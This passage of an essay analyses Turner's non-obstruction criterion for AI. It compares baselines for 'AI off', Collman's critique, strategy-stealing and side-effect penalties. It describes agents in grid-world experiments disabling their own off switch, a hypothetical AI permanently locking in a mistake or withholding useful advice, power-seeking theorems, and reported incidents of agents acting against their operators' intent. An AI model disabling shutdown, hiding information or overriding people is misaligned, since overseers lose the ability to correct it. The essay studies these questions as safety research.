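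The formula above assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. An appendix to the paper instead uses pol, which reflects what the agent knows how to do. Somebody could choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win when they don't know which ticket it is. The paper's example has five possible final states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With the same random rewards and no discounting, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of the final states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five, even though its surroundings haven't changed. Turner's landscape also uses pol, so an AI could raise people's scores just by teaching them something.

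Heitzig and Potham combine goals differently. For each goal, they take the probability that a person will achieve it, discounted for delay, and raise it to a power greater than 1. They suggest squaring it, which gives more weight to reliable options. They then add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. A person who can be sure of achieving whichever of eight goals they choose therefore has three bits of power.

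This measure can hide a spike. If the scores in the table are percentage chances of achieving each goal, and we ignore the discount, the squares add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1 with the AI off, which gives zero bits. With the paperclip maximiser on, they add up to about 1.001, which gives barely more than zero. So by this measure the paperclip maximiser does no harm, although it makes three of the four goals almost impossible. The blue-paint helper gives about 0.59 bits and the empowering AI about 0.97. The problem is much smaller with a realistic number of goals. For a thousand goals, a 50% chance of achieving each gives about eight bits, so an AI that guaranteed one goal and ruined the rest would cause a large loss.

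Heitzig and Potham mainly want an AI to increase a long-term total of power across many people. They also mention that this total could be a constraint, so that it must never fall, or must never drop below its starting value. They warn that such a constraint might be impossible to satisfy. Even if an AI could satisfy it, some goals could become much harder to achieve as long as others became easier.

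Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture links an AI's power to human power. It holds that if an AI's goal isn't aligned with what people want, the best policies for that goal tend to cause catastrophes because they involve taking power. Turner and colleagues proved that in certain simple environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open, but they did not settle when this disempowers others. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to theorems of this kind, including theirs.

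In November 2020, Turner described the AI systems of his time as non-obstructive, like calculators, and did not think they were taking power from people. He added that even AI below human level would be obstructive if it gradually eroded people's control over the future. His judgement is hard to extend to the autonomous agents of 2026, since IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that a security company counted 59 publicly known incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend.

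## What does leaving the AI off mean?

The examples so far took the scores for life without the AI as given. In a real deployment, somebody has to work out what would happen if the AI stayed off, and the answer can determine whether the AI passes Turner's test. Suppose an AI leaves people with 40 points out of 100 for each of their goals. If they would have had 50 without it, it obstructs all of those goals. If a rival company's AI would otherwise have taken over and left them with 10, the same AI passes, even though it behaves no differently.

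Most literally, leaving the AI off means that nobody ever activates it and everything else goes as it really would. This never-activated baseline matches the decision the AI's owners face, which is whether to activate it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), a paper on designing AI that changes the world very little, gives a way to make this baseline precise. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. "Off" then means the futures in which the gas blocks the signal. This avoids having to imagine owners who decided against using the AI and who might have behaved differently in other ways too.

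### A disaster that was coming anyway

Suppose another laboratory's AI will kill everyone in March, whatever we do. We activate our own AI on 1 January, and it kills everyone within two weeks. For any goal that depends on how things stand at the end of the year, people score 0 whether our AI is on or off. The test allows ties, so our AI counts as non-obstructive for these goals. Turner noticed this problem himself.

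Philosophers call this pre-emption, and it is a problem for the counterfactual view, on which an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Batman dies of a heart attack shortly before a cannonball would have killed him, so on this view the heart attack did him no harm. The paper models the two ways of dying as separate events, which lets the heart attack count as the cause of his death, but it grants that a causal model can't settle by itself whether someone suffered harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) instead compares an action with a chosen default. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs before Eve can, the default is that Alice doesn't steal them, and the paper ignores the theft by Eve that would have followed. Either approach would let us blame our AI for the deaths in January. But choosing a default can require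 a moral judgement. Alice doesn't normally have to give Bob golf clubs, but if she is ethically obliged to, the paper makes giving them the default. Philosophers still disagree about the counterfactual view. Hanna (2016), in *Harm*, defends it against the pre-emption objection, and Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that a rival account fails when someone performs several actions at once. A paper announced in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) still calls counterfactual accounts dominant.

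### An accidental bomb

The never-activated baseline can also make a well-meaning AI count as obstructive. Turner imagines a friendly AI whose activation sets off a nuclear bomb through a freak chain of small effects. People end up with 0 points when they could have had 50, so the AI is obstructive even though it meant no harm. Turner explains that his test concerns an AI's actual effects, so the AI fails it even though it would pass a test of what it was trying to do.

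The verdict also depends on whether anyone could have predicted the explosion. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for a different candidate partly as a result, and swings the election. They don't think this should count as a high impact, because many minor events could have swung an election that close. They therefore look for changes that someone could have predicted from knowing that the AI was on.

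Attainable utility is an average over chance events, so Turner's test can treat the bomb in a similar way. Suppose the friendly AI would give people 70 points if no bomb went off, and the chance of an explosion is one in a million whether the AI is on or off. The expected scores are then almost exactly 70 with the AI on and 50 with it off, so the AI passes. But if turning the AI on overloads a faulty circuit at a missile base, and leaving it off carries no such risk, the AI fails once the chance of an explosion exceeds about 29%. This seems right, since its owners would want to know about the circuit however friendly the AI was. Someone must still decide which small causes to treat as chance. If the game tree includes every cause in full detail, the explosion is no longer a chance event, as in Turner's original case.

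### Switching on a near-copy

A commenter on Turner's proposal pointed out that people whose AI failed to start would probably reboot it or switch on a similar one. Suppose people would get 30 points with an AI and 50 without one. They have ten nearly identical copies of the AI and would try each in turn before giving up. If they left the first copy off, they would switch on the second and still get 30, so the first copy passes. The second passes because of the third, and so on. Only the tenth copy fails, because leaving it off would mean doing without AI and getting 50, but people never reach the tenth copy because the first one works.

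The commenter suspected that the regress could also distort the behaviour of an AI that tried to satisfy the test. After hundreds of failed starts, only people who really liked rebooting computers would still be trying, so the AI might give their goals special attention. The commenter admitted this might be complete nonsense. Armstrong and Levinstein's wire has the same basic problem. They note that if the gas blocked the signal, the designers would likely try again, and they suggest adapting other methods to make the AI ignore those later attempts.

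### The designers on their own for a month

Turner suggested the month without the AI in his reply to this commenter. He hadn't meant "off" so literally, and wanted people to ask what the designers could reasonably achieve on their own in that time. He found this easy to imagine for himself, and wasn't tempted to imagine switching on a similar AI.

This rules out the near-copies, because switching one on would not count as the designers' own effort. It also deals with the disaster in March. With the AI off, people could have made good progress towards their goals during January, but our AI kills them within two weeks, so it is obstructive. It doesn't help with the accidental bomb, which goes off within the month and affects only the case where the AI is on.

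Like the one-year limit, this time limit misses later harm, such as an AI that waits until February to kill everyone. Scoring people's position when the time runs out doesn't help if we value that position by what will really happen next, because the disaster caused by the other laboratory's AI in March makes it worthless. We have to value the position as if that AI were not coming.

That assumption can class an AI as obstructive even when it would save us. Suppose an AI can stop the disaster in March, but it needs so many factories in January that people score 45 instead of 50. The AI obstructs them by the month-long baseline, although they would be foolish to leave it off. The never-activated baseline gives the right answer here, because people would score 0 without the AI. Turner's baseline is better for judging whether an AI takes away abilities that people already have, but it isn't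 enough on its own to decide whether to deploy the AI.

It is also unclear what counts as people's own efforts. Few would object to counting work done with calculators. But if a company already relies on AI to write its software, its engineers would get far less done in a month without that AI. Including this older AI in the baseline makes the test harder for a new AI to pass if the older one was useful, and easier if it did damage.

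### One clickthrough maximiser after another

Turner gave an example of how earlier damage can make the test too easy. People switch on a clickthrough maximiser, a system that tries to make people click on as many advertisements as possible. It steers the world towards clicking, which leaves everyone a little less able to pursue their own goals. People then switch on more of these systems, and finally a weak but helpful AI that barely improves matters.

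The numbers in the table are invented. People start with an attainable utility of 100 for each of their goals, and each clickthrough maximiser takes away a fifth of what remains.

| System switched on | Score with it off | Score with it on | Compared with leaving it off | Compared with the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clickthrough maximiser | 100 | 80 | obstructive | 20 lower |
| Second clickthrough maximiser | 80 | 64 | obstructive | 36 lower |
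| Third clickthrough maximiser | 64 | 51.2 | obstructive | 48.8 lower |
| Weak helpful AI | 51.2 | 52 | non-obstructive | 48 lower |

The helpful AI passes because people would have only 51.2 points without it, even though they have lost nearly half of what they could once do. Turner concluded that we should compare deploying an AI with an earlier state of affairs, such as the early 21st century, rather than with literally not switching it on. He anticipated the reply that people might have deployed something equally bad if they hadn't deployed the clickthrough maximisers, and he thought this was just another badly chosen baseline.

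The original baseline shows how much people have lost overall, but it is a poor guide to what they should do next. The helpful AI falls 48 points short of it, even though it caused none of the loss. If people refused to switch on any AI that left them below 100, they would reject this one and stay at 51.2. They need the latest baseline to judge what the new AI contributes, and the original baseline to notice the overall decline.

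Small losses can also add up without any single AI failing the test. With a margin of 2%, thirty-five systems in a row could each take away 2% of what remained, leaving people with about 49 of their original 100 points. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but describe this as a patch for one particular issue. Turner acknowledges that a group of non-obstructive AIs could still push the world in a bad direction.

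Two AIs can do serious damage together even when each passes with no margin. Suppose either one alone would reduce people's scores from 100 to 50, and both are running. Switching one off makes no difference while the other stays on, so neither obstructs anybody by the never-activated baseline. Some philosophers respond to such cases by holding that several events can harm a person together. *Plural harm* argues that Neil Feit's version of this idea, the best known, is fatally flawed, and casts doubt on whether any version will work well enough.

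### A world without powerful optimisers

Since other AIs cause so many of these problems, we might compare each new AI with a world that has no powerful AI in it. In a critique of non-obstruction, Joe Collman objected that this baseline is not well defined. The idea of a particular system staying off is simple, even if it may be hard to calculate what would happen. But to rule out every powerful optimiser for any of the goals in *S*, we would have to decide what counts as one. Collman pointed out that people might become extremely powerful optimisers if they kept improving their biology and connecting more closely with one another. Ruling this out would forbid some of what people could achieve by their own efforts, but allowing it would bring a powerful optimiser back into the baseline.

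He also described how such a baseline could leave an AI protecting a result that it could have improved. The numbers in this version of his case are invented. Suppose the baseline is a world without powerful optimisers, where people would score 50 for each of three goals, art, science and sport. They switch on an AI, X, which is non-obstructive by this baseline. X then lets somebody else build Y, a rival AI that mainly promotes art. With Y running, people score 95 for art and 55 for each of the other two goals, so all three scores are still above the baseline. Y then takes steps that people can't reverse, to make its result permanent.

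X is powerful enough to undo Y's work and give people 80 for all three goals. But Turner wanted the condition to hold at later points in the game too. If X stopped acting now, someone who wanted art would score 95, but if X undid Y's work, they would score 80. Undoing it would therefore obstruct that goal. To meet the condition, X has to shut down or keep acting in ways that protect the 95.

This argument depends on a change of baseline. When people activate X, we compare it with a world without powerful optimisers, but later we compare it with the actual world, which includes Y. If we kept the original baseline throughout, X could undo Y's work, because 80 is more than 50. But X could then also cut the score for art from 95 to 50, even if art was what people really wanted and they already had it.

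Collman advised stating the required scores directly if we only want people to do moderately well at every goal. For example, we could require an AI to leave people with at least 50 points for each goal. This is much simpler than imagining a world without powerful optimisers, but somebody has to choose the number. After the three clickthrough maximisers, a requirement of 60 would rule out the helpful AI, while a requirement of 50 would allow a new AI to take away another point. Collman also considered comparing the AI with people who know everything it knows, though that comparison mainly addresses human mistakes.

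### Baselines in measures of side effects

Researchers who want to stop AI agents from causing side effects have to choose a baseline as well. In their work, the agent itself usually has an incentive to stay close to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state).

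Here *d* measures how far the current state departs from the baseline, and β sets how much weight this departure gets. One of Krakovna and colleagues' measures, relative reachability, is based on how much harder it has become for the agent to reach each possible state. It therefore concerns the agent's options, whereas Turner's test concerns the human's. They tried three baselines on simulated agents in small grid worlds.

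The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, but it also penalizes the agent for changes the agent didn't cause. In one experiment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the person eats the sushi, nobody can restore it. Agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt when the penalty was relative reachability, or a related measure based on attainable utility. Using the early 21st century as the baseline for a new AI has a similar flaw. If a drought has halved the world's harvests since then, the loss is blamed on the AI.

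The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the current world with the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so there is no penalty for leaving the sushi alone. But another experiment rewarded the agent for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from it. With five of the eight penalties tested, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

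The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its most recent action. The agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it rescues the vase, so it has no reason to undo the rescue later. None of the agents with this baseline put the vase back. To catch delayed effects, such as those of setting a vase down on a moving belt, the researchers predict how events would unfold after each action if the agent then did nothing.

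*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) later showed that this can go badly wrong. Suppose an agent is driving along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. It is penalized for accelerating, because the car would hit the pedestrian if the agent then did nothing, and the penalty applies whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to brake. The ordinary inaction baseline does better, because the pedestrian would have been safe if the agent had never set off.

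In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude that researchers need a new baseline that gives agents a reason to undo harmful side effects but not the task's intended effects. They add that doing nothing is often unsafe. An agent that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash, and if it took over from a human driver, doing nothing from the start would probably cause a crash too. Krakovna and colleagues also note that an agent driving along a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would crash if the agent did nothing.

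The same thing can happen with Turner's stricter condition, which compares the AI staying involved with it stopping, at every point after activation. An AI that runs a city's power stations could treat people badly and still meet this condition, as long as the power would fail without it. The comparison at activation offers some protection, but only if people could foresee how dependent they would become.

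An idle AI also differs from an absent one. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that people might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had done something, which could affect economic policy and later AI research. They suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on.

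Krakovna and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but not when they counted all changes. Turner's test also counts only losses, but it counts losses to the human, so someone whose goal required a working off switch would do worse if the AI disabled it.

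Side-effect researchers mainly use a baseline to separate what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway. Krakovna told a commenter that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. But Turner leaves some things that really would happen, such as the disaster in March, out of his month without AI because he thinks they would make the comparison useless.

| Baseline | What it gets right | Where it fails |
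|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever activates this AI | Matches the choice its owners face | Excuses an AI if a disaster or a near-copy would do the same damage; blames it for freak accidents |
| The designers' own efforts for a month | Leaves out near-copies and later disasters | Misses slow harm; gives no credit for preventing a later disaster; "own efforts" is vague |
| The world before a series of AIs | Reveals gradual decline | Blames the latest AI for earlier damage and unrelated changes |
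| A world without powerful optimisers | Leaves out rival AIs | Has no clear boundary, since people could become powerful optimisers too |
| A fixed score for every goal | Needs no imagined world | Somebody has to choose the score, whatever people could achieve already |
| Starting state | Easy to observe | Gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause |
| Inaction from the start | Ignores changes the agent didn't cause | Can lead the agent to undo its own useful work |
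| Inaction at the latest step | Removes the incentive to undo useful work | Gives no reason to stop harm already under way; too lenient where doing nothing is dangerous |

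## What happens when humans pursue their goals badly?

In Turner's definition, the score for life without the AI depends on pol, the rule for how people would actually act, including their mistakes. Someone may want one future but work toward another. In 2021, Joe Collman based a critique of non-obstruction on this point. He wasn't certain of it, and began by writing that either he was confused or non-obstruction wasn't what he wanted.

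### Spikes without the AI

Turner expects the landscape without the AI to be fairly flat. Collman answers that if it were, people would have little reason to worry about the future. People usually fear that humanity will become extremely good at pursuing goals and then choose the wrong one or miss the one it chose, not that it will stay equally mediocre at pursuing every goal. Either mistake leads to a spike in the landscape, meaning a future that scores very well for a few goals and badly for the others, even if the AI we are testing stays off.

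He also describes how such a mistake might happen. People narrow down the range of goals they might have, wrongly exclude their real goal, and optimise for what is left. They can then sacrifice anything that matters only under the goals they have ruled out. Suppose a town's planners write down what residents want from a new district and forget about quiet. Nearly every plausible version of the residents' goal gives quiet a little value, but the planners build for the one version that gives it none. The district scores 100 by that version and less by all the others, and the residents discover the omission when they move in.

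A default spike outside *S*, such as a world full of paperclips, leaves people with almost nothing for any goal in *S*. Nearly any AI would do better for those goals, so Collman thinks the test would do little more than rule out hellish worlds. A spike inside *S* is more of a problem, because a non-obstructive AI isn't allowed to lower it.

### The 1980s-hairstyle utopia

Collman's example is a world that people have optimised, perhaps by mistake, into a paradise for fans of 1980s hairstyles. This could happen if somebody released a powerful system too early and nobody could recall it. It would happen whatever goal people had, so every run of Turner's game without the AI would end in the same future. The scores below are invented.

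| Situation | 1980s hairstyles | Music | Friendship | Exploration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off, hairstyle system released by mistake | 95 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 38.75 |
| Non-obstructive AI | 95 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 53.75 |
| AI that points out the mistake, so people take time to think | 90 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 86.25 |

Almost everybody would choose the last row, but the hairstyle enthusiast loses 5 points in it, so the AI in that row is obstructive. The AI in the middle row is non-obstructive because it improves on what people would have done for themselves, even though it steers them towards much the same mistake.

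The stricter condition, which applies at every point after activation, makes this worse. Suppose people would notice the problem in five years and could still reach the last row. If the AI then stopped them, it would obstruct the other three goals. If it let them go ahead, the hairstyle goal would end up with 90, and the AI would have failed the comparison at activation. It can satisfy both conditions only if this situation never arises. So it acts early, while people are still heading for the hairstyle future, and makes the middle row permanent. Switching it off would then not help anyone with any of the four goals at any point. Collman stresses that the AI would do this because it could predict that people would come to prefer the last row.

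Turner found the example a little strange because it implies that a civilisation could be competent enough to avoid ruin by AI and still end up with hairstyles no matter what it wanted. Collman agreed that one spike covering all of *S* was very unlikely. He expected many narrow spikes, each helping a few goals while harming a few similar ones.

### Advice that the AI may not give

In Collman's second example, the AI does nothing irreversible. A person's true goal is either *P* or *Q*, but they can't yet tell the two apart, so they would act the same way with either goal. Their current plan is ideal for *Q* and poor for *P*. The AI knows of another plan that is 99% as good for *Q* and much better for *P*. Collman didn't say how much better, so the 0.90 in the table is invented.

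| | Score if the goal is *Q* | Score if the goal is *P* | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps quiet | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| AI describes the other plan | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.945 |

A person who heard about the other plan but still didn't know whether they wanted *P* or *Q* would sensibly switch to it, because switching raises the expected score as long as the chance that they want *P* is above about 2%. But switching also lowers the score for *Q* by 0.01, and under the strict rule, a gain on one goal can't offset a loss on another. So the AI must not mention the plan. Collman thought cases like this would be common, and that an AI following the rule would often have an incentive to hide information to keep people from changing their minds.

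The advice lowers the score for *Q* only because the person is unsure of their goal. Someone who knew they wanted *Q* would ignore the advice and still score 1.00. The rule therefore blocks advice to people who don't know their own goals, and Turner's argument for a wide goal set began from the claim that none of us know our own goals.

In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Non-obstruction applies the same idea to the goals one person might have. Collman objects to it whatever the baseline, because an AI following it would choose a change that raised a single goal's score by 1 point over one that lowered one goal's score by 1 and raised every other goal's by 10. He first suggested that an AI should instead maximise the total across *S*, provided that people had chosen *S* well. He later decided that this missed the point, because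 the result looks nothing like corrigibility. An AI that maximises the total may ruin any one goal if the others gain enough, and that goal could be the one people actually have.

### Is the landscape really spiky?

Turner accepted that a non-obstructive AI would preserve spikes inside *S*, and that people should hope for something better. But he doubted that there would be many spikes to preserve, because of the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano explains this assumption in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

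Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each controlling 1%, and each group could copy whatever the AI does. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99% of the total. Christiano credits this strategy-stealing argument to Jessica Taylor. The name comes from game theory, where in some games the first player can adopt any winning strategy the second player might have had.

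Turner applies the idea to one person who might have had different goals. If a person who wanted paperclips would do best to earn money and make allies, a person who wanted music could do the same and then spend the money on orchestras. The two would do about equally well, so the landscape would be roughly flat. Turner adds that his disagreement with Collman doesn't depend on this.

Christiano thinks the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough that people can mostly act as if it were. He lists eleven ways it could fail. Some concern how much effort people make. If an AI with 1% of the resources spends all of them on shaping the future, and humans spend a tenth of theirs, the AI does about 9% of the spending. Others concern the goals themselves. It may be easier to persuade people to adopt a simple ideology than a subtle set of values, so people with subtle values can't copy a strategy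 of persuasion. A small group can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the majority can't usefully make the same threat back.

The most relevant objection comes from Wei Dai, who commented on Christiano's post that people make all kinds of mistakes an ideal strategist would not, including failing to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that people needn't understand the strategy, because they could ask an AI to gain influence on their behalf and keep them in control of the results. That may answer Wei Dai, but it doesn't help Turner much, because his baseline has the AI off. If people have no other trustworthy AI, they have to copy the strategy themselves.

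Another version of the assumption is closer to what Turner needs, because it compares goals directly. The post *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* first measures how strongly a system pursues a goal. It ranks all possible plans by how well they serve the goal, and finds the fraction *q* such that a random pick from the best *q* of them does as well as the system. The system's optimisation power, in bits, is −log₂ *q*, so a system that does as well as a random pick from the best 1/1,024 of plans has ten bits. A method for building AI is compatible with strategy-stealing if this number varies little across the goals people might give the AI.

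The number is likely to vary, according to the same post, because current training methods are much better at goals that are easy to measure. Its example is an AI that sincerely tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks. If the AI is far better at making money for Google than at leaving the world in a good state, Pichai might give it a great deal of power to make money and find that his other values were poorly served. He might have little choice if Google's competitors were using similar systems. This is the kind of default spike Collman had in mind, at an easily measured goal. Even equal optimisation power across goals wouldn't guarantee a flat landscape, because ten bits of optimisation may achieve most of an easy goal but very little of a hard one.

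Joe Carlsmith later added to these doubts in a talk on competition after the arrival of advanced AI. He argues that even if people solve technical alignment, good values may lose to "locust-like" ones focused on growth and power for their own sake. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes the view that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value of the best ones, and that many futures that seem wonderful fall far short. If that view is right, people who aim slightly wrong would lose most of the value they could have had.

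A commenter on the critique defended flatness in another way, granting that people might pursue the wrong goals but asking why they would miss some goals by more than others. If they fell equally short on every goal in *S*, the landscape would be low and flat. Collman replied that this would take a remarkable coincidence. People who aimed at A would have to hit B and get 70% of what they could have had, people who aimed at B would have to hit C and also get 70%, and so on through the whole set.

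Nobody can compute a real landscape, so the argument rests on judgement. Collman seems right that mistakes wouldn't cancel out so neatly. How much this matters depends on the baseline. If "off" means what the designers could do alone in a month, they have no time to build a hairstyle utopia, and the tallest spikes disappear. The case of *P* and *Q* still applies, because it needs only a modest difference between two plans and a person who can't tell which they need.

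### A description, not an instruction

Turner's main reply was that he had meant non-obstruction as a description, not as a constraint for an AI to satisfy while it looks for a high-scoring policy. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but are not a plan for reaching the moon. Collman didn't see the distinction. He answered that non-obstruction must constrain something, and that in his examples it rules out behaviour that people want.

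Turner's reply addresses the most alarming part of the critique. The AI in the hairstyle example locks in a mistake in order to satisfy the condition, and an AI that isn't trying to satisfy it has no such motive. But the test still misclassifies AIs when we use it only to describe them. The AI that offers good advice about *P* and *Q* counts as obstructive, while the one that keeps quiet counts as non-obstructive.

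Turner also argued that human incompetence is a problem for corrigibility as well as non-obstruction. People who pursue their goals badly enough will also correct an AI badly, so being able to correct it won't save them. He thought that real people were reasonably good at pursuing the goals that matter here. Collman replied that people's competence isn't fixed, because an AI can tell them things that make them much better at getting what they want. Strict non-obstruction forbids this whenever it would lead to a worse outcome for some goal in *S*. Literal corrigibility doesn't forbid it, since an AI can give honest advice and still let people correct it.

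They also disagreed about what people would do with extra resources. Turner had said that an AI could help with two exactly opposite goals by giving people a lot of money and shutting itself off. Suppose one person wants as many trees in a valley as possible and another wants as few as possible. Collman imagined that the second person relies on software with a hidden bug that drops minus signs, so it plants trees instead of clearing them. More money would then make this person worse off. The AI could shut off without giving any money, but it couldn't ask everyone to wait while somebody fixed the bug, unless the delay didn't harm the person who wants more trees. Turner replied that he had never claimed money would help every conceivable person. Collman accepted that the case was meant only as an illustration, and thought a generous margin would probably solve the problem.

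### A margin of 2%

After they talked it over, the two agreed that the strict rule was a problem. Turner suggested that a small margin would deal with the likely cases, and Collman accepted this. The condition becomes something like:

for every goal *P* in *S*: V(*P*, pol(*P*), on, π) ≥ 0.98 × V(*P*, pol(*P*), off, π).

The AI may now describe the other plan to the person who can't tell *P* from *Q*, because 0.99 is more than 0.98. In the hairstyle example it still may not point out the mistake, because the enthusiast would get 90 and the relaxed condition requires 93.1. It could do so if the enthusiast lost 1 point instead of 5. Collman expected the loss to be small in realistic cases. If people spent a few thousand years thinking before committing to anything, they might give up a fair amount, but he didn't think it would be as much as 2% of what they could attain.

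The 98% figure was only an example. Collman wanted a formula for the margin needed for a particular goal set, but didn't have one. He wouldn't have minded whether the margin came out at 0.01% or 0.001%, but 80% would have meant that something strange was going on.

A percentage also needs a zero point. If someone's scores run from −100 to 0 and they would get −50 without the AI, then 98% of that is −49, so an AI that does nothing fails because −50 is below −49. Forethought offers a scale on which near-term extinction scores zero. It counts a near-best future as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

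On that scale, a 2% margin allows a 2% risk of extinction as well as a little unwelcome advice. Suppose people would score 100 without the AI, but with it they have a 98% chance of scoring 100 and a 2% chance of extinction. Their expected score is 98, so the AI passes. Few people would consider that risk trivial, so a margin of this size would need a separate limit on the risk of catastrophe.

The losses allowed by the margin also compound over many deployments, which is how the thirty-five systems described earlier could halve what people can attain. We could instead let all thirty-five share a single 2% loss, about 0.06% each. But the advice about *P* and *Q* lowers what people can attain under *Q* by 1%, so the AI would again have to withhold it. If the margin is wide enough for every system to give useful advice, the systems together can do serious damage.

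### Humans who know what the AI knows

Before they settled on a margin, Collman tried changing the baseline. For each goal, the AI would have to leave people at least as well off as they would be if it were off and they had all of its knowledge.

This reverses the verdict on *P* and *Q*. People who knew everything the AI knows would already have found the better plan, so the baseline becomes 0.99 for *Q* and 0.90 for *P*. The AI that describes the plan now matches the baseline, while the one that keeps quiet leaves people at 0.40 for *P* and fails. The change also makes the test much stricter. An AI that knows something useful and does nothing would be obstructive, because people do worse without that knowledge. A pocket calculator contains very little information, so it could still pass.

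Collman gave up the idea after another commenter asked what would happen if people told the AI that their goals weren't on a spike. The commenter thought the AI might even work this out for itself, since people who really wanted paperclips could have built a paperclip maximiser instead of a non-obstructive AI. Collman replied that this would be a claim about people's competence rather than their goals. It would mean that they never aim at the wrong target and that they hit every target in *S* about equally well. An AI that believed this would be planning for people more skilful than the real ones. He decided that assuming people know whatever the AI knows would have the same effect.

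Such an AI could arrange things so that people do well if they act perfectly and arbitrarily badly if they don't. Suppose people would score 50 without the AI. It rebuilds their power grid so that they score 80 if the operators never make an error and 0 if they make one. The AI passes if we assume the operators never err. But if the real operators have an even chance of making an error, the expected score is 40, less than people would score without the AI. The AI fails Turner's original definition, which uses the real operators, once the chance of an error is above 37.5%.

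One could try to avoid this by assuming well-informed humans when the AI is off but predicting how real humans would behave when it is on. The AI would then have to bring real people up to the level of imaginary experts for every goal in *S*, which may be impossible. Collman concluded that assumptions of this kind are safe only if they are true, and he saw no easy way to make them true. A realistic pol requires the AI to protect the results of people's mistakes, while an idealised one lets it ignore the mistakes they will keep making.

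### People without a payoff function

All of this assumes that each person has a payoff function, which Turner conceded is unrealistic. Suppose a woman would rather live by the sea than in the mountains, in the mountains than in a city, and in a city than by the sea. No payoff function fits her preferences, because living by the sea would need a higher payoff than itself. Her attainable utility is therefore undefined, so the inequality neither holds nor fails.

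Turner expected that non-obstruction may stop making sense as a claim about an AI's actual effects as one relaxes the assumption that humans pursue their goals well. People might then have to use a version about intentions, in which the AI tries not to reduce what they can achieve. This version would lose some of the original's appeal, since people could no longer apply the test without looking inside the AI.

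Milder departures from the assumption cause fewer problems. A man may be undecided about how much of his career he would give up for his family, but clear about everything else. We can describe him with several payoff functions, one for each trade-off he might reasonably accept, and put them all in *S*. The inequality works as before, but a loss has a different meaning. If *P* and *Q* are guesses about a single hidden goal, only one of them is real, and the small loss to *Q* may not harm him. If they are two things he cares about, the advice does harm one of them, and he has to judge whether the gain is worth it.

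The hardest case is a person whose goals are still forming. In the discussion below his post, Christiano distinguishes the preferences people state when asked from their actual preferences. He thinks the best guide to their actual preferences is what they would say after some idealised process of reflection, but he allows that any particular process could go wrong and leave a person selfish, with values opposed to those they hold now. If we score an AI by what people would want after reflection, the score depends on which process we choose. An AI that talks to people while they reflect can also influence the payoff function by which we judge it. We could instead use the conclusions they would have reached with the AI off, but they might have reached better ones with its advice.

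## How does non-obstruction differ from corrigibility and intent alignment?

If people have no exact payoff functions, Turner thought we might have to settle for an AI that tries not to reduce what they can achieve. An AI can try this and fail, or succeed without trying, and both trying and succeeding are different from letting people correct it. Turner grades an AI's results on a scale, for one goal at a time.

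### Five steps for one goal

The scale holds the human policy function fixed and measures only how the AI's policy changes the human's score. The last column uses invented numbers for a goal on which a person would score 50 out of 100 with the AI off, 90 with the best possible AI policy, and 0 with the worst.

| Step | Condition for goal *P* | Score with the AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Maximally impact aligned | V(*P*, pol(*P*), on, π) = the highest value any AI policy could give | 90 |
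| Impact aligned | V(*P*, pol(*P*), on, π) > V(*P*, pol(*P*), off, π) | above 50 |
| Non-obstructive | V(*P*, pol(*P*), on, π) ≥ V(*P*, pol(*P*), off, π) | 50 or above |
| Impact unaligned | V(*P*, pol(*P*), on, π) < V(*P*, pol(*P*), off, π) | below 50 |
| Maximally impact unaligned | V(*P*, pol(*P*), on, π) = the lowest value any AI policy could give | 0 |

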